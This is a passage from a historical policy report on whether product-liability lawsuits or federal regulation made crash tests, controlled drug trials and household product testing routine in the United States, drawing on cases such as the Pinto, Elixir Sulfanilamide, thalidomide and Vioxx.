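Doctors were the first profession to blame car design for injuries. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces smashed by dashboards, persuaded Walter Chrysler to make the knobs and handles of the 1937 Dodge less dangerous. The war interrupted this work, and medical societies took it up afterwards. Colorado's medical society asked for seat belts in all cars in 1953, and in February 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers for doors that stay shut, seats that stay in place and interiors that absorb energy. Both requests went to the industry, but by the end of 1955 the delegates of the American Medical Association had lost patience and urged the president to seek a national body to approve and regulate car construction.

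Congress was slow to respond. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings from 1956 and then spent years on a modest bill to set safety requirements for cars bought by the government. President Johnson signed it in August 1964. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) lists the 17 features that the government specified in June 1965, from padded dashboards and impact-absorbing steering wheels to backup lights. A New York statute also led the major carmakers to fit seat belt anchorages in all their 1962 models, and front belts became standard in 1964.

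William Haddon, a physician in New York's health department, gave the reformers a theory that injury results from a transfer of energy to the body, which can be studied and reduced like any other cause of disease. He and another physician described the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car. This collision depends on the vehicle, even though a driver usually has something to do with the first one. Haddon also argued from public health experience that automatic measures do more good than measures that depend on people's cooperation.

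Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an aide to New York's governor, had met Haddon through work and brought these ideas to a wider public with a magazine article in 1959. He later became an assistant secretary of labor and hired Nader, a young lawyer, as a consultant on highway safety. According to Albaum, Moynihan's review of a book Haddon edited, or perhaps another review of it, helped interest Senator Abraham Ribicoff in the subject. Ribicoff opened hearings in March 1965, and Nader helped his staff prepare them.

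Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. Their first answer, the one given on television, was $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. The company later said the right figure was $193 million, presumably on a much broader definition.

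Lawsuits contributed indirectly to what followed. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out late in 1965 and opened with an attack on the Corvair, a General Motors car whose handling was already the subject of many suits. The company hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in those suits, and they also looked into his private life. When this became public, the company's president had to apologize to him before Ribicoff's subcommittee. The scandal badly weakened the industry's opposition to a bill that Johnson had sent to Congress in March 1966. Without the Corvair suits, General Motors would have had less reason to investigate Nader, but the suits concerned the car's handling and had no direct bearing on crash tests.

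Johnson's bill would have allowed federal standards only if existing ones still looked inadequate after two years. The carmakers proposed to write voluntary standards instead, with an exemption from antitrust law. Ribicoff and Senator Warren Magnuson insisted on federal standards without the wait, and both houses passed the bill unanimously. The Senate committee argued in its report that voluntary standards had largely failed and that buyers could not judge which car was safer. Nader had already written in 1958 that a few court decisions might give the industry some incentive, but that judges lacked the authority and resources to deal with car design.

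### How the 1966 Act works

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Johnson signed on September 9, 1966, requires the government to issue safety standards for new vehicles but contains no crash test itself. The standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective criteria. They must also be performance standards, which state the result a car must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, a standard might limit how far a steering column can move toward the driver in a crash at a given speed, without saying how to build the column.

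Requirements of this kind lead naturally to tests. If a standard limits what can happen in a collision, someone has to crash a car to find out whether it complies, and the criterion is objective only if another laboratory would get the same result. Carmakers had themselves asked for performance standards because they did not want the government designing cars.

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet every standard, and federal officials buy some of the cars and test them afterwards. Unlike a new drug, a new car model does not need government approval before it goes on sale. A manufacturer may rely on calculations or on tests of a similar model, so it does not strictly have to crash-test each new one. But if it certifies a car that then fails the government's test, it faces penalties and a recall. The 1966 Act required manufacturers to notify buyers of safety defects, and a 1974 amendment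 made them repair the defects for free.

Federal standards overrode inconsistent state standards but did not replace lawsuits. Under the Act, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Several carmakers have lost in court even though their cars passed every federal test.

### When crash tests became compulsory

According to Commons, the government issued its first standards on January 31, 1967, for cars built from the start of 1968. Most covered components, such as tires, brakes, belts and door latches, which a manufacturer could test on a bench. The standards and programs that involve crashing a whole car arrived over two decades.

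| First applied | Test | What happens if the car does badly |
|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | Standard 204: into a barrier at 30 mph; the steering column may move back no more than five inches | The manufacturer cannot certify the car |
| January 1968 | Standard 301: into a barrier at 30 mph; only a small amount of fuel may leak | The manufacturer cannot certify the car |
| 1977 models | Standard 301, extended: a moving barrier hits the car from behind at 30 mph and from the side at 20 mph | The manufacturer cannot certify the car |
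| 1979 models | New Car Assessment Program: into a barrier at 35 mph, with dummies | The government publishes the result |
| 1987 to 1990 models | Standard 208: into a barrier at 30 mph, with dummies protected automatically | The manufacturer cannot certify the car |

The steering column rule dealt with the same hazard that had injured the driver in Larsen. It took effect about ten weeks before the court decided his case, so his lawsuit cannot have produced the rule. Carmakers had also begun changing their cars before the rule took effect. Commons notes that collapsible steering columns became standard on most 1967 models, after the hearings, when a law had become inevitable. Carmakers acted because they expected regulation. In theory, the prospect of lawsuits could have had the same effect, but before 1966 carmakers had much less reason to expect them.

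The two 1968 crash tests checked the steering column and the fuel system, which are only two of the things that can kill someone in a crash. Neither test measured whether the crash would have hurt anyone. Tests that measure injury directly took a long time to introduce. They require an engineer to put an instrumented dummy in the car and compare the forces on its head, chest and legs with what a person can survive.

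In 1969 the government proposed requiring cars to protect people automatically, which in practice meant airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Until then, Standard 208 had required only seat belts. A rule issued in 1970 was supposed to take effect within about three years, but carmakers sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court held that the test dummy was not specified precisely enough for the test to be objective. Further deadlines passed without the requirement taking effect, under presidents of both parties. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified doing so. In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a rule that covered a tenth of 1987 models and all 1990 models. Compulsory crash tests with dummies therefore did not cover all new cars until about 23 years after the Act. Most of the delay was political,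 but some had a technical cause, since a test that gives different results in different laboratories is a poor basis for a legal requirement.

The ratings program made crash testing routine sooner because cars did not have to pass its test. Congress had ordered the government in 1972 to inform buyers about crashworthiness, and the first published results covered 1979 models. The program's 35 mph test is considerably harsher than the legal minimum of 30 mph, because a car carries about 36% more energy at the higher speed. The only penalties for a bad result are lost customers and embarrassment, but these count as a consequence under the definition used here. However, the government chose which cars to test and did not cover every model.

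A crash at these speeds is severe but not extreme. Hoenig cites a 1972 federal study that put half of deaths in frontal collisions above the equivalent of a 33 mph barrier test. A car that only just met a 30 mph standard would therefore have offered no assurance of protection in roughly half of fatal frontal crashes.

General Motors and Ford had been crash-testing cars for years before the Act, but the Act extended testing to nearly every model and added a penalty for failure. Crash testing became routine in this sense in 1968 if a test of the steering column and fuel system is enough, or in the late 1980s if the test has to measure injury.

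Lawsuits, rather than federal standards, could also explain why testing grew after 1968. Ford's count of 170 tests in ten years and then thousands fits either cause. The company enclosed its barrier in 1968, added a building for crashes between vehicles in 1975 and opened a second barrier in 1980, while new standards and crashworthiness suits were both multiplying. But lawsuits alone probably would not have led every carmaker to use the same speeds, barriers and limits. Several tests on Ford's list, such as the frontal impact into a rigid barrier and the impact at an angle of 30 degrees, match procedures in the federal standards. The Larsen court also discussed the Act and treated it as an addition to the common law, so its decision was not independent of the Act.

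*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* attributes most of the fall in American death rates that came from better vehicles to the standards issued up to 1984 and to manufacturers' later voluntary changes. It also calls litigation central to the struggle to mandate safer cars. But nothing in the record before 1968 suggests that litigation was close to producing a common crash test without a mandate.

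### The Pinto

The famous lawsuit *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) involved the Pinto, a car that Ford had crash-tested. Ford developed the small car in a hurry for the 1971 model year and put its fuel tank behind the rear axle. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion, Ford crashed prototypes and production cars to learn how the tank would hold up in rear impacts and whether the car would meet a proposed federal rule. The rule would have required cars to survive a 20 mph impact with a fixed barrier without losing much fuel.

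The Pinto did not meet the standard. When a production car was tested at 21 mph, the filler neck tore away from the tank, a bolt on the axle housing punctured the tank, and fuel got into the passenger compartment. Modified cars did better, including one with a rubber bladder inside the tank and one with the tank above the axle. The court's opinion lists the prices of fixes that Ford could have made but did not, most of them under $10 a car. For $15.30 a car, a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more room for the metal to crumple would have made the tank safe when a large sedan hit the car from behind at 34 to 38 mph.

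In May 1972, a Ford Pinto about six months old stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In February 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million as a condition of denying Ford a new trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1981.

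Federal law had not prohibited the Pinto's design. The fuel-system standard in force when Ford built Grimshaw's car covered only frontal crashes, and the Pinto could meet it. A proposed rule for rear impacts was not final in time, and a later version first applied to 1977 models, the year Ford changed the Pinto's fuel system. The verdict came after the redesign and so cannot have caused it, though earlier Pinto suits may have influenced it. In June 1978, under pressure from federal safety officials, Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million older Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats.

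A proposed regulation gave Ford one of its reasons to run the crash test, but because no final regulation was in force, Ford could ignore the result. About seven years later, liability law penalized Ford for doing so, with the test as evidence. A company could conclude from this either that it should fix the problems its tests reveal or that it should be careful about what it tests.

The lesson a company draws from a lawsuit depends partly on the size of the penalty. Fitting the $15.30 package to 1.5 million cars would have cost Ford about $23 million. The original punitive award in the Grimshaw case was more than five times that, but after the judge reduced it, the case cost Ford about $6.6 million before interest and legal fees, less than a third of the cost of the package. Ford also faced other Pinto suits, the recall and damage to its reputation, so its total cost was much higher. But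 when Ford chose the design around 1970, courts were still divided on whether carmakers had any duty to protect people in a crash, and Ford could not have known that a jury would one day see its test results.

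## How did controlled trials of drugs become routine?

From 1938, federal law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked. Liability for dangerous medicines was much older. As early as 1852, New York let the victim of a mislabeled poison sue a dealer she had never dealt with, so the privity rule protected sellers of such medicines much less than it protected carmakers. If lawsuits alone can lead an industry to test its products, drugs should be a favorable case.

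A safety test before sale checks whether a drug harms people at the dose on the label, and it can begin with feeding the drug to rats. A trial of effectiveness measures whether patients who take the drug do better. A trial can be randomized and controlled, which means that researchers assign patients at random either to get the drug or to join a comparison group, called the control group. British researchers published the first famous randomized trial of a drug in 1948. American regulators never made randomization compulsory for every drug, but it became the usual way to meet the standard they set in 1970.

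### Medicines before 1938

Patent medicines, which had trademarked names and often no active ingredient, made up 72% of American drug sales by 1900, according to *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a short history by Junod, a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, wanted the federal government to evaluate new medicines. When this didn't happen, it set up its own council in 1905, which charged manufacturers a fee to check their drugs' ingredients and safety. Drugs that passed could carry the association's seal, and only those drugs could be advertised in its journal.

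This private scheme lasted until 1955, and failing it carried a real penalty. However, manufacturers could ignore it if they did without the seal, and the council had neither the money to run clinical studies nor the authority to demand them. It relied mostly on the opinions of its expert members. Its founders wanted to drive commercial quackery out of medicine, and Junod doesn't mention lawsuits among their reasons.

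The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required no tests either. It let federal chemists seize adulterated or misbranded drugs, and it made manufacturers list eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, on the label. Many manufacturers dropped these ingredients rather than list them. But in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the Act a year later, but only to cover such claims when they were meant to defraud.

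Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, showed how little that amendment could do. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized the product in the mid-1930s, the maker produced letters from grateful customers, and the government matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court ruled that the maker had not intended to defraud anyone, and Banbar stayed on the market until 1938. In a private lawsuit, a patient's family would instead have had to prove that he would have lived if he had not trusted Banbar.

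Liability also discouraged some of the doctors who would have had to run trials. Junod writes that as late as 1934 state courts expected doctors to keep to accepted methods and tended to treat experiments as malpractice. A doctor therefore risked a suit if he tried out a new treatment, but was fairly safe if he used an untested one that all his colleagues used. In 1935 the Michigan Supreme Court accepted that medicine could not progress without some experiments, and allowed them if the patient consented and the method did not depart too far from accepted practice. One state's ruling can hardly have changed medicine across the country.

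### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. In September Massengill began sending out 633 shipments.

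A Massengill drug containing diethylene glycol killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and so would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that the chemical could damage the kidneys. The FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had labeled it a "solution", it would have broken no federal law.

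The government's penalties were small. The National Library of Medicine's *29751. Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, an official notice of judgment, records a guilty plea and a $16,800 fine, and its *29752. Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records another plea and a $9,300 fine. The fines totaled $26,100, or roughly $250 for each death.

The victims' families did better in the civil courts. TIME's *Post Mortem* (December 1937) reports that Massengill began settling their suits within about two months of the deaths, and had paid at most $2,000 for each by then. By October 1938 the families had collected over $150,000, according to TIME's *Massengill Pays*. *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* (Buratovich, 2022) puts the eventual total above half a million dollars. Liability cost the company roughly six to nineteen times as much as the fines. The higher total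 would have exceeded the $300,000 in assets the business had built up over forty years.

These were nearly ideal conditions for deterrence. The injuries came within days or weeks, pathologists could trace them to one ingredient of one product, and the families knew whom to sue. The company also owned enough for the threat of a suit to matter. It still ran no test, and a federal agent who visited the plant reported a "total lack of testing facilities", as TIME's *Fatal Remedy* recounts. (The local chamber of commerce disagreed and praised the company's well-equipped laboratories.)

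The most likely explanation is that nobody at Massengill suspected a defect. Managers who see no chance of a defect will consider even a cheap test a waste, however large the damages would be. Massengill himself said his company could not have foreseen the results. A legal duty to test applies whether or not the manufacturer suspects a defect.

One careless firm is not enough evidence to judge the whole industry. Several competing brands of sulfanilamide were already on sale without a comparable disaster, and fear of lawsuits may have made their manufacturers more careful. But liability did not stop an untested poison from reaching 15 states, so Congress passed a law to prevent that from happening again.

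### The 1938 Act

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, describes a long struggle that the public hardly noticed in his history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Most newspapers ignored the bill or disliked it, largely because it threatened their advertising revenue. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

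The bill's drafters were told to stay within the existing framework, in which the FDA policed violations after they happened, and they did not set out to create a licensing system. Cavers thought Congress would have rejected anything more ambitious, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run a comprehensive licensing system. The Elixir deaths sped up the bill and also led to its section on new drugs, which was added with relatively little discussion.

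Under the new section, reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), nobody could ship a new drug across state lines without first filing an application with full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety. The government could refuse the application if the company had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". If the government did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day, though officials who needed more time could extend this to 180 days. This fell short of premarket approval, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it, because a company could go ahead if the regulator did not act.

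The Act also exempted drugs intended only for investigation by qualified experts. Some exemption was needed so that new drugs could be tested on patients, but this one let companies distribute unproven drugs with very little supervision. The exemption became important with thalidomide.

From 1938, the law required practically all new drugs to be tested for safety before sale, but the quality of the tests varied enormously. The law did not specify a method or require animal tests before human ones. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies often gave samples to local doctors and asked how they liked them. A doctor might write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and all had got along fine. Such letters satisfied the law, even though the tests they described followed no protocol that a second tester could repeat.

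### The method before the duty

Doctors had better ways to test treatments well before they had to use them. James Lind, a British naval surgeon, compared six treatments for scurvy in twelve sailors and published the result in 1753, though the navy did not issue citrus fruit to its ships until 1795. For two centuries after Lind's experiment, researchers lacked a reliable way to decide which patients got which treatment.

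Random assignment matters because doctors tend to give a new treatment to the patients most likely to recover. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely, and that 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones recover with or without treatment. A doctor gives a useless drug to 40 mild and 10 severe cases, and 41 of them recover, or 82%. Among the 50 untreated patients, 10 mild and 40 severe, only 29 recover, or 58%. The drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points. If patients are assigned at random, each group will have about the same mix of mild and severe cases, and the false difference will largely disappear.

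Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician, applied this idea to streptomycin, a new antibiotic that looked promising against tuberculosis. After the war, the British government could afford enough for only 55 patients, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. Most patients would have to go without the drug anyway, so the Medical Research Council, the government's research body, could justify choosing at random who received it. The results, published in 1948, showed convincingly that the drug worked.

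American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and ran much larger studies. One, by the Veterans Administration, lasted more than eight years and enrolled over 7,000 participants, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*. Junod writes that the American work gave patients more effective treatment but produced less conclusive data. National pride influences who gets the credit for the modern controlled trial. Junod cites a historian who calls it largely American, while Chalmers (2013), in *The UK Medical Research Council and clinical trials, 1934-1960*, quotes a medical editor who calls the randomized trial a British invention. In both accounts, the trial came from public research bodies and academic statisticians, and a shortage of the drug helped. Neither account names manufacturers' fear of lawsuits as a cause.

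Controlled trials then spread among researchers, although researchers had no legal duty to run them. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, so more than half had one. Drug companies seem to have been slower to adopt the method. Louis Lasagna, an expert on drug testing, told a Senate committee around 1960 that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". By then the method had been well known for more than a decade, and injured patients had been free to sue throughout that time.

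### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold from the late 1950s. It seemed almost impossible to take a fatal overdose, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug as Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier.

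Kelsey found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical science, as FDA historian John Swann explains in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. She also wanted data on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete within the 60 days, which kept it from taking effect. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that thalidomide might damage the nerves. Her wartime research had shown that drugs could pass from a mother to a fetus, so she asked for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superior, but he supported her.

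In November 1961 a German pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, reported that thalidomide appeared to be causing severe malformations in babies, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, reached the same conclusion independently. Many had shortened or missing arms and legs. Estimates of children harmed worldwide range from about 8,000 to more than 10,000. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, so the drug never went on sale in the United States.

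Americans still took thalidomide under the exemption for investigational drugs. Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were involved. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental, and some of their doctors were unsure too. Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among the patients, while Swann gives more than 600. Both report 17 affected births in the United States. Swann attributes about ten to the company's trials and about seven to tablets that the parents had brought from abroad.

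The 1938 Act was therefore better at keeping drugs off the market than at controlling how they were tested. Its effectiveness also depended heavily on who reviewed the application. Helen Taussig, the American heart specialist who brought news of the birth defects back from Europe, was convinced that the American system would have let thalidomide through. The same company's cholesterol drug, MER/29, was allowed onto the market in 1960, partly because employees had falsified animal results, and it later gave some patients cataracts.

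Still, thalidomide allows an unusually direct comparison. Its makers and distributors could face damages claims in West Germany, Britain and the United States. They sold it freely in West Germany and Britain, and Richardson-Merrell was pressing hard to sell it in the United States. It could not do so because it first had to submit evidence, and an official refused to accept bad evidence.

### What the 1962 amendments added

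Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since the late 1950s, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. The companies defended their prices by saying that research was expensive. This drew attention to the quality of the research, which turned out to be poor. A former medical director of one company agreed that many drugs fail during research, but said the problem was that the industry sold so many of the failures.

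The industry and the American Medical Association fiercely opposed Kefauver's bill, and by mid-1962 it was struggling. In July his staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

The text of the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made four changes that matter here:

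- A manufacturer had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what the label claimed. Such evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.
- A company could no longer start selling because the government had let a deadline pass. The FDA had 180 days either to approve the drug or to offer the company a hearing.
- The FDA could demand reports of animal and other preclinical tests before a company tried a drug on people, and a signed promise from each investigator to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on.
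- Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or contrary to the patient's interests.

The effectiveness rule was the largest change, but it had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The controls on investigational drugs dealt with what had gone wrong in the United States. Kefauver had been complaining about useless and overpriced drugs before the disaster, which gave him the votes to act.

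The industry may not have understood what it was agreeing to. "Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard in American law, and lawyers have pointed out that Congress could easily have chosen a stricter one. The words "adequate and well-controlled" came out of a last-minute compromise. According to an account Junod cites, the companies missed the significance of these words, while a government lawyer saw at once that they gave the agency "all kinds of power".

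Critics argued that the new rules would raise prices and keep useful drugs off the market. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. The missing drugs probably included both worthless and useful ones, but the averages don't show how many of each.

### From a phrase in the statute to a standard

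The FDA had proposed tighter rules on investigational drugs in August 1962, before Congress finished its work, and it issued them in January 1963. Before starting human trials, a company now had to file a notice that described the drug, the animal results and the planned study. The rules also divided human trials into phases. In present practice, the first phase usually gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn about side effects and doses. The next is a controlled study of up to a few hundred patients, followed by larger trials with several hundred to several thousand patients.

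The FDA could refuse an application for a new drug if no good trials supported it. Older drugs were harder to deal with because Congress, in a section of the 1962 law reproduced on GovInfo, had treated applications already in effect as approved. But Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 for evidence that they worked. In 1966 the agency hired the National Research Council to do this. Thirty panels of experts rated every claim for every drug, using the manufacturer's data, the scientific literature and their own experience.

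The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations from the market. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief", often with no protocol and almost never with a statistical plan. These studies were typical of what companies produced when they faced liability and had to show that their drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Lawsuits could not easily have forced companies to show effectiveness, because a patient who takes a useless pill usually just stays ill, with no injury that can be traced to the pill.

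Manufacturers fought the withdrawals, and a full hearing for each drug would have made the review take many years. The FDA therefore wrote rules defining an "adequate and well-controlled" study, which Congress had left vague. A study now qualified only if it compared patients on the drug with another group. That group could receive a placebo (a dummy treatment), another drug or no treatment. In some cases, it could be past patients whose outcomes were already known. A company that wanted a hearing had to offer positive results from at least two clinical studies.

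The FDA issued these rules in September 1969. A federal court in Delaware struck them down in January 1970 because the agency had not let the public comment first. The FDA issued them again in May, and the same court upheld them later that year in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Richardson*. Also in 1970, a federal appeals court in *Upjohn v. Finch* let the agency take Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics, off the market, although many doctors had testified that it worked. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1973 in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. It accepted the FDA's definition and agreed that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly fell short. It also found that this manufacturer had offered enough evidence to get a hearing.

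By the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of requests for hearings and granted none. Companies now knew what kind of study they had to run and what would happen if they did not. The testing of new drugs probably became systematic, as this report defines it, between 1963 and 1970. That was 25 to 32 years after safety tests became compulsory and 15 to 22 years after the streptomycin trial.

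### When the lawsuits came

The two big groups of American drug lawsuits from this period both involved Richardson-Merrell, and courts resolved them only after Congress acted. The company took MER/29 off the market in April 1962, after FDA inspectors found the falsified data. It pleaded no contest to criminal charges in 1964 and paid an $80,000 fine. About 1,500 patients sued, most of them after the withdrawal. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a California appeals court upheld $175,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages for a man with cataracts. That year a federal appeals court threw out a $100,000 punitive award in *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell*, partly because it worried that hundreds of such awards could destroy the company.

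American thalidomide claims took longer, and most ended in settlements in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Neither these settlements nor the MER/29 verdicts could have caused the 1962 law or the 1963 rules. They might have led companies to take their trials more seriously in the later 1960s, but by then the FDA was refusing drugs without adequate trials, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the FDA.

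The threat of lawsuits could have influenced drug makers before the lawsuits themselves did, but the old studies suggest that it had little effect before 1962, although drug makers had faced it for decades. It was mostly a threat of negligence suits until the California court adopted strict liability in January 1963. Strict liability would have added less for drugs than for other products, because under the official comments to section 402A, a properly prepared drug with a proper warning is not defective merely because it carries an unavoidable risk.

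Britain and West Germany offer a check on the American story, because thalidomide was on open sale there and many more families had claims.

| | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide leaves the market | Late 1961 | November 1961 |
| First tightening of drug testing | 1964: a government committee starts to review new drugs, without legal powers | 1964: an amendment requires manufacturers to report on their tests |
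| Thalidomide settlements | 1968, for 62 families; 1973, for most of the others | 1970 |
| Licensing law that covers effectiveness | Passed 1968, in force 1971 | Passed 1976, in force 1978 |

Both countries began tightening drug oversight years before the families received any settlement money. Manufacturers agreed to submit new drugs to the British committee although no statute required it, which shows that an industry can accept systematic review without a legal duty. But the government set up the committee, and companies had good reason to expect a law if they refused.

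The licensing laws fit the pattern less neatly. The British government published its plans for the Medicines Act in 1967, and Parliament passed it in October 1968. The first 62 families settled with Distillers, the company that sold thalidomide in Britain, in February 1968, so the settlement did not prompt the law. West Germany would have needed a new law anyway, because a European Community directive of 1965 required member states to license drugs on the basis of their safety and effectiveness. It passed one in 1976, six years after Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks in the middle of a long criminal trial of its managers. Publicity around the trial and the settlement may well have helped.

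In all three countries, officials started to demand better evidence while the families' claims were still unresolved. This counts against the idea that American courts were unusually slow and that faster compensation elsewhere led to testing. However, the three cases are not independent, because the countries were all reacting to the same disaster and watching each other.

### What liability did after approval

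Once trials were compulsory, lawsuits served a different purpose, which was to expose risks that emerged after approval. Even a trial with several thousand patients can miss a rare side effect, and a manufacturer may later learn of problems it would rather not publicize. Patients who sue can make the company hand over its internal records.

The Supreme Court endorsed this role in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, had received an injection of the nausea drug Phenergan for a migraine. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method her clinic used. A jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her about $7 million. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for a label that the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed, six to three, because a manufacturer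 may strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency's permission. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits can uncover unknown hazards. Levine's own suit was instead about how to act on a risk of gangrene that Wyeth and the FDA had known about for decades.

The painkiller Vioxx is a better example of lawsuits bringing out hidden information. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after one of the company's own trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. Thousands of people sued, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as consultants for plaintiffs, published a study based on documents from the litigation about trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001 an internal Merck analysis had counted 34 deaths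 among about 1,070 patients on the drug and 12 among a similar number on a placebo. That summer the company sent the FDA figures that were counted differently, which made the gap look much smaller. Merck denied that it had misled anyone.

A clinical trial had shown that Vioxx was dangerous before most of the lawsuits began. The lawsuits revealed how much the company had known three years earlier, which gives other companies a reason to report bad results promptly. They also depended on the system that Congress had created in 1962. Merck had run the Alzheimer's trials hoping to win approval for a new use of the drug, and without those trials the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had no count of deaths to find.

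## Did lawsuits lead makers of household products to test them?

The evidence on whether lawsuits led to testing is more direct for household products than for cars and drugs, where it consists mostly of dates. Around 1970, a law professor working for a federal commission wrote to manufacturers that had been sued and asked whether the suits had changed their products. None said that a court decision had. The commission was considering whether the country needed a general product safety law. Congress passed one in 1972, but companies could still sell most household products without anyone's approval.

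### The National Commission on Product Safety

Congress authorized the National Commission on Product Safety in 1967, and President Johnson appointed its seven members in March 1968. Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer, chaired it, and the other members included the head of a research laboratory and the director of product testing at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The Commission held 22 days of hearings, according to *Governing Safety*, a historical study of the dispute over industry self-regulation. The Commission reported in June 1970, and the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) reprints its main findings and recommendations.

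The Commission estimated that accidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home each year, permanently disabled 110,000 of them and killed 30,000. The annual cost might exceed $5.5 billion. These totals presumably include many accidents with sound products, such as a fall from a ladder that wasn't defective. Elkind told the senators that a comprehensive safety law might prevent 10% to 20% of the injuries and deaths, or 3 million injuries and 4,500 deaths a year at the midpoint. These figures are rough, since he also said the Commission had found no good source of injury data.

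The Commission named 16 kinds of product that included unreasonably dangerous models, among them ladders, toys, color televisions and power tools. Glass doors and panels caused about 150,000 injuries a year, although manufacturers already knew how to make safety glass that does not break into jagged pieces. Some vaporizers, which parents used to humidify a sick child's room, heated water to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit, and a small child could easily tip them over.

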